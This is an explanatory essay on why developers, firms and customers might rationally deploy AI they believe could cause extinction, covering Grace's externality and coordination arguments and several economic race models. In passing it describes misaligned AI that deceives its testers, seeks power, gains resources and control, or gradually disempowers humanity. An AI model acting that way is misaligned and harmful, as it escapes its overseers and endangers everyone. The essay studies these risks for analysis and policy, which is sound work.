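# Why actors might rationally build AI they believe could cause extinction

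## The puzzle and Katja Grace's answer

Much of the writing on extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is about how likely AI is to end humanity and which technical failures could lead to that. Another question is whether the relevant actors would still build or use a system they believed might cause extinction, and whether doing so could be rational, in the narrow sense of serving their own goals given what they believe. These actors are all the developers, companies, governments and customers whose choices add to the risk.

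One reassuring answer is that almost nobody would want to deploy an AI system if people knew it threatened humanity. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, expressed this view at a press event in Paris in June 2023. He said AI would run in a data center with an off switch, and "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't ...", according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. LeCun also called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", but his point about not building unsafe AI doesn't depend on that, so someone who takes the threat seriously could also find it comforting.

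Katja Grace had argued against this kind of reasoning ten months earlier in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (6 August 2022), a short page from AI Impacts, a research project she runs on the future of AI. Her thesis is that knowing AI systems pose an existential risk seems unlikely to "reliably" eliminate the economic incentives to deploy them.

Grace uses the word "reliably" to allow that knowledge of the danger may sometimes deter people, and denies only that anyone can count on it. The thesis does not imply that everyone will build dangerous systems, or that those who do are justified. It is also slightly broader than the page's title, since "existential risk" usually includes outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. One of Grace's examples is about gradual disempowerment of this kind.

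### How the argument works

Part (a) of the argument is about externalities. An externality is a harm that someone's choice does to other people, such as the air pollution from a driver's exhaust. Extinction would be an extreme case, because nearly all of the loss would fall on other people, while the benefit of using a risky system goes to whoever uses it. Grace argues that what a user personally stands to lose by taking the risk can therefore be small compared with the benefit, even if they care unusually much about humanity's future.

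She attaches three conditions. The action must bring only a risk of extinction, or a risk far in the future, so that the actor can still enjoy the benefit. The actor must not value humanity's survival, or a slightly higher chance of it, radically more than everything else in their life. And the system must be materially useful to them. Her examples are a client tempted by a cheap AI lawyer and a developer deciding whether to deploy the largest model to date.

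The actors in these examples, even the one with a legal bill at stake, accept only a slightly higher chance of extinction, not certain extinction. The added risk, written Δp, is how much one actor's choice raises extinction risk compared with what would happen if that actor abstained. If twenty campers have already lit fires in a dry forest, a twenty-first fire adds little to the chance that the forest burns.

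The campfire also illustrates part (b), where Grace argues that coordination problems shrink the added risk further. A person who believes that others will take the same action and cause the same harm anyway has less reason to hold back. In Grace's strongest case, many people choose independently whether to use dangerously misaligned systems (systems whose goals conflict with what people want), and all of them expect enough use to destroy humanity in the long run. Even those who would have refused if the decision were theirs alone then have a reason to go ahead.

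If everyone reasons this way, the result can be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain, since a driver who switched sides alone would crash. Bad equilibria come in different kinds, and Grace does not specify on her August page which kind she means.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if neither built. For example, each person at a concert can get a better view by standing, but if everyone stands, they all have sore feet and the same view as before. In a coordination game, each side wants to build if the other builds and to abstain if the other abstains, like two friends who would each enjoy a party only if the other came. Roughly speaking, actors who would build even if nobody else did, for the reasons in part (a),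 can end up in a prisoner's dilemma. Actors who would build only because they expect others to are in something closer to a coordination game, and a credible assurance that the others will hold back might be enough to stop them.

### Why such situations might be common

So far the argument shows that people *could* have reason to run the risk. Grace also thinks such situations are likely to be common if advanced AI poses an extinction risk. She gives four reasons, mostly without data.

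One reason is delay. In a large class of scenarios, she writes, the catastrophe comes at least decades after the decisions that led to it. This supports her argument because the actor benefits first and many of the victims are people not yet born. It is also the reason that weakens most if people come to expect the catastrophe sooner. Taylor reported that of the 119 chief executives who answered a survey at a Yale summit in June 2023, 34% said AI could destroy humanity within ten years and another 8% said within five. People with these views can't assume that the harm is decades away.

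Another is that people commonly give future strangers much less weight than they give themselves now. As evidence, Grace notes that people rarely send large parts of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it. That shows indifference only to distant people alive today, though it would be odd if people were more generous to those who don't exist yet. Economists often include a similar preference in their calculations. The Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh pointed out in a lecture, published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), that discounting human lives at 5% a year makes one life today worth more than 8 billion lives five hundred years from now. Leigh thinks most people would reject that conclusion when they see it stated. But Grace's claim is about how people behave, so the evidence about giving is more relevant to it.

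Her third reason is that many people say they do not intrinsically care whether humanity exists in the long run. This can follow from what philosophers call a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not harmed by missing out. Someone with this view still has reason to care about extinction if it might come within their own lifetime or their children's, so the third reason depends on the first.

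The last reason is that an AI whose goals roughly match what its owner wants in the short term can benefit the owner at first and harm everyone later. Grace imagines a system that aggressively optimizes for mining coal. It could make money for a coal company for years, then do great damage, including to the company, if it gained the resources and control to mine coal on a destructive scale.

### Where the argument came from

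Grace credits no predecessors on her page, though both parts of the argument have them. In an early article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described reductions in existential risk as global public goods, which the market may undersupply. A commenter quotes the article in *X risks are a tragedies of the commons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A public good, such as street lighting, benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it. Both arguments rest on a gap between private and social interest, which Bostrom uses to explain why people do too little to protect humanity and Grace uses to explain why they might actively endanger it.

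In June 2022, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) had come closer to Grace's question. Carlsmith asks why anyone would deploy a system that is in fact misaligned and will therefore seek power in ways its designers never intended. He separates what decision-makers *believe* about the system from the costs and benefits they care about. Some will deploy it by mistake, because it passed their tests or deceived them. Grace sets that case aside and asks what happens when the actor knows about the danger.

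Carlsmith covers that case too. The incentives he lists for deploying a system include profit, power, prestige, solving social problems and keeping up with a competitor. Several of these remain even if the system is misaligned, since it may earn money for a while or its owners may expect to contain it. The deterrents are lost sales from an unreliable product, legal costs, damage to reputation, fear for oneself and one's family, and concern for everybody else. On balance, deployment can be "individually rational" but very bad in expectation for society.

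Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions. As with emissions, one deployment may hardly raise the overall risk, but small risks accumulate across many actors. He thinks the comparison is weaker in another respect, because a polluter's personal losses from climate change are usually small and late, whereas a person who deploys a catastrophic AI system could be among its first victims. He also imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and can design vaccines or win elections for whoever employs them. Even if people knew that the chimps might seize power some day, he thinks some would find them too useful to leave in the laboratory, and those who held back would lose out to rivals who used them.

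Carlsmith is more cautious than Grace about how far this goes in practice. He does not expect anyone to deliberately deploy a system that is obviously useless to them. He also observes that drug companies race each other without a collapse in safety, possibly because markets, regulators and liability law keep standards up. In the Hear This Idea interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace called his work more careful than her own attempts to lay out the case for AI risk.

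Grace's August argument supports one step of a longer argument. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a wiki page she wrote with two colleagues, starts from the premise that people will build superhuman AI systems that pursue goals, partly because such systems are economically valuable. It applies this premise even to systems that look existentially risky, and without some account of incentives, a reader could fairly ask why anyone would build those. The later *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) includes an argument similar to part (b), that competition can produce results none of the competitors want, as with nuclear weapons in the twentieth century, and that AI will intensify such competition. Grace and Young concede that it is unclear whether AI will increase or reduce competition.

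Economists have since reached a similar conclusion. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh writes the problem as the inequality MSB(M) > MPB(M), meaning that the marginal social benefit of effort M spent on reducing extinction risk exceeds the marginal private benefit. He gives three reasons for the gap: future people cannot vote or pay for their own protection, countries can free-ride on each other's precautions, and innovators profit more from dangerous capabilities than from defenses against them. Unlike Leigh's point about future people, Grace's argument holds even if only people alive today matter, because one actor still bears a tiny share of the loss.

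### Risk, rationality and who is choosing

The August argument is about people accepting a known risk of extinction, not knowingly killing everyone for money. A developer who was sure that switching on a system would end the world that afternoon would gain nothing from it, so the first condition in part (a) would fail. Carlsmith similarly expects that some actors may knowingly accept a "non-trivial (though probably not overwhelming)" risk of their own death or permanent disempowerment. Under part (b), however, someone certain of doom can still have a reason to deploy if they are just as certain that doom will come whatever they do. The decision depends on how much risk deployment adds, which can be close to zero even when the total risk is high.

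A choice to build such AI can be rational and still be wrong. Grace states on her August page that a person who risks humanity for private gain will take more risk than is socially optimal, so her explanation of this failure does not excuse it. In her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she writes more bluntly that AI researchers "do not have a moral right to endanger the world".

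Whether the actor is a developer or a customer also matters. The AI lawyer's client makes one purchase among millions, which adds a tiny risk and saves a modest amount of money. The developer of the largest model may add far more to the risk and has a career at stake. Evidence about one does not settle whether the argument fits the other. It could fit ordinary customers very well but poorly fit the heads of AI companies, who have more influence over the outcome.

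### The December 2022 essay

Four and a half months after the August page, Grace's essay seemed to point the other way. Her stated conclusion is modest. She is unsure whether any particular attempt to slow AI is a good idea, tentatively guesses yes, and mainly wants people to think about it. But she also argues that slowing AI is more feasible than those who dismiss it suppose. She writes that people make real choices about technology in the face of economic forces "feebler than commonly thought", and she lists valuable technologies that societies have held back. She also suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any nonzero pressure as unstoppable.

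Her simplest example is that people eat almost no sand, even without a treaty against it, because eating sand is in almost nobody's interest and people know this. Grace argues that if AI poses a large enough risk within our lifetimes to be a bad deal for each individual, then avoiding it is, in theory, much like avoiding sand. Spreading good information might be most of what is needed, though irrational people and people with unusual values would remain a problem. LeCun later made a similar remark, but without Grace's condition. She allows in the same essay that this condition may fail, since building risky AI might be good for the people who make the decisions, for instance because the harms take a while to arrive and those people care a great deal about a chance at scientific success.

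One text holds that actors who know the danger still have an incentive to build AI, and the other that this incentive is weaker than people assume. Both can be true, since the incentive can remain but be weak enough for a regulator or a change in public mood to overcome. But they suggest different outcomes once the danger is widely known. Which is more likely depends largely on how soon the harm would come and how much difference one actor's restraint would make.

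## When the private benefit exceeds the private loss

Part (a) of Grace's August argument, the part about externalities, is a comparison between what an actor gains and what they risk. She doesn't write it as a formula, but a few symbols make it easier to test. Let B be the private benefit, meaning whatever the actor personally gains from building or using the system. Let L be the private loss, meaning how bad extinction would be by the actor's own lights, counting both their own life and their concern for other people. The added risk is Δp, as before. The actor gains by going ahead when

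B > Δp × L

Society gains only when everyone's total benefits exceed Δp times everyone's total losses. The externality is the gap between this condition and the actor's private one. If an actor cares only about their own life and nobody else benefits from what they do, the largest risk they would accept is about eight billion times the largest risk society should accept, because about eight billion people would die and the actor counts only one of them.

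### The client and the developer

In the first example on the AI Impacts page, a client can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. The client thinks the AI lawyer has bad goals of its own and that moving resources to such systems is gradually disempowering humanity, which they care about. B is $9,900. Grace gives no figure for Δp, so suppose it is one in a billion. The client would then choose the human lawyer only if L were more than $9.9 trillion. If they cared only about their own life and valued it at $10 million, their expected loss would be one cent. If we assume disempowerment is as bad as death and value everyone's life at $10 million, the expected loss to the world is $80 million.

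Grace's second example is a developer who must either deploy the largest model to date or try to call off the project. They believe that models will become dangerous at some scale, and that there is a 1% chance this model is dangerous. They value humanity's future a lot, but at no more than ten times their own career, so their expected loss from deploying is at most 0.1 of a career. If they would lose their whole career by calling off the project, they would stop only if they valued humanity's future at more than 100 careers.

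Grace says only that calling off the project would be "a huge hit", but the threshold depends on the size of the hit. If the developer lost half a career, the threshold would be 50 careers. If the developer could easily find other good work and lost only a tenth of a career, someone who valued humanity at ten careers would be indifferent between continuing and calling off the project.

The loss to society is far larger than the developer's private loss. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. No career is worth that, but the developer weighs only the part of the loss they care about.

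### The builder dies too

As Carlsmith pointed out, the builder, unlike most polluters, could be among the first victims. That gives even a selfish builder a reason to stop, and economists have a standard way to estimate its strength. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts with the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value an average American life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person. Jones leaves future generations out of this calculation, so it applies to people who care only about themselves. The figure is lower if the danger is further off. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live would have only 30 left to lose in ten years, so Jones lowers the value of that life to $7.5 million.

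A selfish developer should therefore refuse a 1% risk of extinction for a $50,000 bonus, but accept it for shares worth several million dollars. The prospect of dying limits the risks the developer should take, but the calculation still leaves out the other eight billion deaths.

Sometimes that limit is enough. In the case that Grace compared to not eating sand, Δp × L is greater than B even for people who care only about themselves. The AI in that case would probably destroy the world as soon as someone gave it a task, and she classes it with machines that nobody builds because they are worthless to their makers. People might still build one by mistake, but they would have no economic incentive to do so.

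Whether a real case is like eating sand depends on the size of the risk, how soon the harm would come and how long the actor expects to live. The table below assumes a benefit worth $1 million and extends Jones's adjustment, which makes the value of a life proportional to the years left. Each cell gives the largest added risk that a purely selfish person would accept.

| When extinction would come | Person with 40 years to live | Person with 20 years to live |
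|---|---|---|
| At once | 10% | 20% |
| In 10 years | 13% | 40% |
| In 20 years | 20% | Any risk |
| In 30 years | 40% | Any risk |

The higher figures overstate the risk people would accept, because the $10 million value comes from choices about small risks, and few people would take a 40% chance of death for $1 million. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Concern for one's children lowers the risk a person would accept, since the children would have more years to lose. Wealth also lowers it, because an extra million dollars means less to someone who already has many millions.

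This resolves much of the tension between Grace's two texts. In August she mostly described risks that are small or decades away, where B can exceed Δp × L even for someone who knows the facts. In December she described what would happen if the risk were large and near. A person can move from the first case to the second just by learning that the catastrophe is more likely or closer than they thought.

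An intermediate risk, such as 1% within ten years, would be a bad deal for most people but a good one for a founder with a fortune at stake. Learning about the risk could therefore deter most people while the founder still had an incentive to build. The problem would include people with ordinary values who stand to benefit unusually much, as well as the people with unusual values whom Grace mentions.

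### How much altruism would it take?

Another objection is that many people care about others, which makes L larger. A little concern might be enough to change the developer's mind. If they value each of eight billion strangers' lives at one eighty-millionth of their own career, that adds up to 100 careers. Grace's developer values all of humanity at no more than ten careers, or each person at no more than one eight-hundred-millionth of a career. She says the argument holds even for someone who "cares unusually much about the future of humanity", but if concern for strangers adds up person by person, this developer seems to care rather little.

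The calculation probably comes out differently for most people. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looks for evidence in what governments spend on deflecting asteroids. She roughly calculates that the United States has spent up to $3 billion to cut the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by about 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million, and counting people abroad would lower it further. Yet in a 2023 survey, 60% of American adults said asteroid defense should be NASA's highest priority.

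Chevalier offers several explanations. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may struggle to judge tiny probabilities. Countries can also free-ride on each other, as Leigh noted, and most spend almost nothing on protection from asteroids. Her figures don't show how much each of these matters, but they suggest that L is much smaller in practice than the number of deaths would imply.

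It would take more altruism to deter the lawyer's client than the developer. If the client's choice added a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction, they would have to value each stranger's life at about $1,240 or more to be deterred. If it added a one-in-a-trillion risk, the threshold would be about $1.24 million. Altruism is therefore more likely to stop a few developers from taking large risks than to stop millions of customers from taking small ones.

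A developer who cares about eight billion people enough to count their deaths also has reason to count what AI could do for them. A career is trivial compared with 80 million expected deaths, but cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, so a system that prevented most of those deaths would save a comparable number of lives in about a decade. An altruist who believed that AI would do this, and that there was no safer way to achieve it soon, might build the AI out of concern for everyone.

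That would not be an externality, because this altruist thinks the choice is good for society too, whereas in Grace's examples it is good for the actor and bad for society. Making builders pay for the harm they risk could in principle stop choices like those in Grace's examples, but it would not change the mind of someone who had already counted the harm to everyone and still thought the gamble worthwhile.

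### When the gamble looks worthwhile for everyone

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers how much risk a planner should accept when deciding for all of humanity and counting everyone's gains and losses. The planner can run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. The number of people cancels out of the calculation because every person gets the growth and faces the risk.

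The growth rate divided by the risk is ten, so the planner should keep going until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Jones estimates that a year of life for the average American is worth about six years of consumption today. The figure rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them but they would still lose everything if they died.

How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When risk aversion is 1 (logarithmic preferences), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich people are. Rising from six to ten then takes a 55-fold increase in consumption, or 40 years of growth at 10%. The yearly risks over those 40 years add up to about a one-in-three chance of extinction, which the planner accepts.

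With risk aversion of 2, well-being has a ceiling, however much consumption grows. The planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. With risk aversion of 3, the total risk is about 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never starts, even with logarithmic preferences. Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration, so the useful result is how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

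Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that the acceptable risk of extinction varies even more with risk aversion. They suppose that AI raises growth to 30% a year but may kill everyone at the outset. With logarithmic preferences and a 3% discount rate, their planner accepts a risk of up to 45%. With risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%. That is far stricter than the 4.9% limit Jones finds for a similar one-off gamble with risk aversion of 2.

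Much of the difference comes from how they value being alive. Jones chooses his numbers to match what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death. Growiec and Prettner measure well-being relative to the minimum consumption needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. Under their formula, a year of life is then worth over 400 years of consumption, compared with six under Jones's. So the 0.28% limit depends on a value of life far above the one safety regulators use.

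Longer lives change the result more than wealth does. When Jones assumes that AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, the highest extinction risk his planner will accept rises from 4.9% to 29% at risk aversion of 2. In his model, extra years of life don't lose value as extra consumption does, and years of life are also what extinction takes away.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people alive today and compares superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Bostrom supposes that these people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years if it arrives safely and cures aging. Launching it then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth roughly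 40 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching, and from valuing the thousandth extra year as much as the first. When Bostrom relaxes both assumptions, waiting is often better. If the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, his basic formula gives a wait of about nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%. He leaves out future generations, and says the analysis does not support any particular policy on its own.

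Even so, his argument weakens the comparison with sand, because nobody expects sand to save their life. Someone who expects to die within a few decades, and thinks AI could prevent it, might accept a large and immediate risk for selfish reasons. Grace noted this motive in December 2022, writing that delay could mean dying "on the cusp of a utopian eternity". Bostrom adds that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. But people don't always want what would be best for them by this calculation. Haggstrom, aged 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he finds the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

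Self-interest and humanity's interest can also differ over how long to wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against the other dangers that build up during a delay. Binder finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. One reason is that an individual probably can't survive a century's delay, even though humanity can. A builder who wants to live to see the benefits may therefore launch when a longer wait would still make humanity safer, and the people who would have gained from the wait bear most of the extra risk.

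## When a rival may build it anyway

Part (b) of Grace's August argument applies when others will take the same risk anyway. In that case, Δp in the inequality B > Δp × L is close to zero, so even a small private benefit can make building the AI rational, however much the actor cares about humanity.

Suppose a certain system has a 10% chance of causing extinction if anyone builds it, and extra builders don't increase that risk. An actor who is 99% sure that a rival will build the system raises the risk from 9.9% to 10% by building it too. If they care only about their own life and value it at $10 million, they should build the system for any benefit above $10,000. If nobody else were going to build it, the benefit would have to exceed $1 million.

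Δp depends on how the rival would respond to restraint, not just on whether the rival is building today. If the rival would certainly build when the actor builds, but only half the time when the actor holds back, then building adds five percentage points of risk and the benefit would have to exceed $500,000. The reasoning also assumes that extra builders add no risk, as when a single misaligned system would be enough to end humanity. If each builder instead brought a separate 10% chance of extinction, a second builder would add nine percentage points.

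### Grace's three games

A rival also changes B, because falling behind can leave an actor worse off. In her December 2022 essay, Grace uses three small games to test the common claim that AI development is an arms race. In each game, two players decide whether to build, and a player who builds gives up one unit. In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In the "suicide race", if either player builds, everything is destroyed and both lose ten units. The "safety-or-suicide race" combines the two. If either player builds, there is some chance that both lose ten units, and if they survive, a lone builder takes ten from the other.

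If neither player builds, both get 0. If only one builds, the builder expects 9 − 20p, where p is the chance of doom, and the other player loses 10 whether or not doom comes. If both build, neither takes anything from the other, so each expects −1 − 10p. Grace works through only the case where p is 50%, when a lone builder expects −1, but the same rules give payoffs for any p.

| Chance of doom | Build alone | Both build | Abstain while the rival builds | How likely the rival must be to build before building pays |
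|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | −3 | −10 | Building always pays |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | More than 20% |
| 75% | −6 | −8.5 | −10 | More than 80% |
| 95% | −10 | −10.5 | −10 | Building never pays |

When the extinction risk is below 45%, each player does better by building whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 45% and 90%, it is a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. Above 90%, nobody gains by building. At 50%, a player who thinks there is even a one-in-four chance that the rival will build should build too, so mutual restraint is possible but fragile.

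The payoffs are made up, and Grace points out that human extinction would be a far greater loss than ten times the research budget. If doom meant losing 100 units instead of ten, the lower cut-off would fall from 45% to about 8%. The upper cut-off would stay at 90%, because a second builder adds no risk when the rival is already building. A bigger catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier to sustain between players who trust each other. With the larger loss and a 50% chance of doom, a player would have to be more than 92% sure that the rival will build before joining in.

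The fact that many people are trying to build advanced AI as fast as they can doesn't show that racing serves them. Two drivers can race to a red light without either gaining anything. Grace suspects that people keep thinking in terms of a race even where the incentives don't support it. If the players have misjudged p, better information might stop them, and a player may be wrong to assume that the rival can't be talked out of it. She concedes that holding back alone makes little sense against a rival who is known to be racing by mistake, and recommends combining restraint with communication.

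Working on safety can be the better choice even when the chance of doom is low. In a more detailed model, Grace lets each side divide its effort between capabilities and safety. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival works only on capabilities, but half of a player's safety work also makes the rival's system safer. The player's best choice is to work only on safety and give up any chance of winning, because they value a fairly safe victory by the rival more than a chance at an unsafe victory themselves. Grace doubts that the model is very good, but uses it to show that the best choice depends on many uncertain numbers.

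### How careful to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses only how careful to be. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

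If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium safety level s is μ/(en) whenever μ is less than en. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en).

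With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, which raises the risk to 80%. Halving the enmity, e, removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. This is strong evidence that rivalry can erode caution among teams committed to racing, at least if cutting corners helps a team win. The model doesn't show that entering the race was rational, because no team in it can stay out.

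More information increases the risk in this model. With two teams, the risk is 50% if neither knows any team's capabilities, and 67% if each knows its own or everyone's. A leading team that knows its rivals' capabilities is only as careful as its lead allows, and close races are common.

### Does the shared loss cancel out?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to a race already under way. The leader, who deploys first, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader gets its value V, while the follower gets a share S of that value, which Tan expects to be about zero. Otherwise the system causes ruin and each player loses D. With S at zero, the leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. The ruin term is the same for both, so it cancels when a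 player compares leading with following.

For example, let π be 0.5, I be 1, V be 5 and D be 10. The payoff is −3.5 for leading and −5 for following, so a player prefers to lead despite the expected loss. If D were 1,000, leading would still be better by 1.5. Tan calls the range of V in which players deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 2, where leading starts to beat following, to 12, where deploying no longer brings an expected loss. Doubling D moves the upper end to 22 and leaves the lower end at 2, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

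The cancellation is sound, and it explains why the upper cut-off in Grace's game doesn't depend on the cost of doom. But a player in Tan's comparison can only lead or follow. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −3.5 or −5, and a player who could count on the rival to wait would wait too. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as "the default" once the race has begun. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, in which players choose before the race starts and mutual restraint becomes stable once the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. He also accepts that if reliable monitoring showed the rival was far from deploying, the leader would again weigh the benefits against the risk of ruin.

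Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that made everyone more afraid of a large one, would not slow the race by itself. This prediction also assumes that the rival is sure to deploy. If the rival has not yet decided, greater fear can make both players hold back, as it does in Grace's game when doom means a loss of 100 units.

The shared loss stops canceling when one player thinks their own system would be safer than the rival's. Leading then has an extra advantage, D × (π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If a developer gives their own system a 50% chance of being safe and the rival's a 40% chance, and D is 10, the premium is worth 1, which covers the cost of building. With a larger D, the developer would want to go first even if the system were worth nothing to them, so the developers who fear catastrophe most have the strongest reason to race.

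This developer believes that building lowers the risk of extinction, so their Δp is negative. Concern for humanity then becomes a reason to build. But two rivals can both believe they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong. Even the safer one may increase the total risk by entering, if the competition leaves both less time for safety work.

### When rivals can respond to each other

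In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from zero to full speed, so the rival's choice is never fixed. Safety advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed, and whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which firms that are level with each other and with safety advance only as fast as safety does.

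Suppose that the risk per unit of time is a constant λ whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of full speed. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms give up less growth by pacing.

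As in Grace's game, mutual restraint becomes possible as the risk rises, but here a firm in the lead can reduce the risk on its own. The danger depends on the most capable system, so if the leader slows down, both firms are safer until the rival catches up, even if the rival never slows. When the risk is high enough, that safer period is worth more to the leader than the ground it loses. Firms using this pacing strategy still race if safety is too far behind. But they count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

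Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys a system, the firm can race for a while before anyone responds, and a longer delay gives it a larger lead. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal progress.

Distrust can do more damage than a delay in learning that a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models a race in which a firm that stops can't start again and its rival finds out only after a random delay. In the paper's numerical example, disaster comes after one unit of time on average if the firms keep racing. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. With an average delay of 15 units, the rival has a one-in-sixteen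 chance of finding out before disaster. Stopping first can be worth it even at those odds, because a safe future is worth much more than a short race.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival might be irrational and never stop. With the same numbers and an average delay of two units, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm puts the chance that the other is rational below about 9%. Above about 17%, a firm would rather stop first than race forever. Between these levels, rational firms might stop together or might never stop. Faster detection can hurt when trust is low, because each firm is then more tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. The percentages come from an example in which disaster arrives quickly, so they don't show how much trust real companies would need.

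These results seem to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases the danger. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and can't react afterward, so a team can use information about its rivals only to judge how much risk it must take to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also use information to reward restraint and respond to cheating. Openness is therefore more likely to help if companies can still change course after they see what their rivals are doing.

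### The prize and the shared danger

None of these models measures how much of the rush comes from competition and how much from the externality. Gan (2026) tries to separate the two in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three labs go through a takeoff period, which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

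In Gan's model, racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. If they followed a common rule that maximized their joint value, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. Racing labs move faster because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, which Gan calls the hazard externality, and because each hopes to take the prize from the others.

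How much of the gap between racing and the common rule each force explains depends on which one Gan removes first. If he removes the contest for the prize first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If he removes the hazard externality first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterward closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will take more risk for the same prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap, or 44% when Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%.

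In Gan's model, Δp is 18 percentage points when rivals carry on. If one lab slowed to the pace of the common rule, the others would cut the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That reduction is only about a quarter of what the common rule achieves, but it is well above zero. Each lab in this model creates its own share of the danger, whereas in Grace's game one builder is enough to create all of it. A leading lab that says its restraint would make no difference is assuming something closer to Grace's game. In Gan's model the lab would still race, because it could lose the prize by slowing down.

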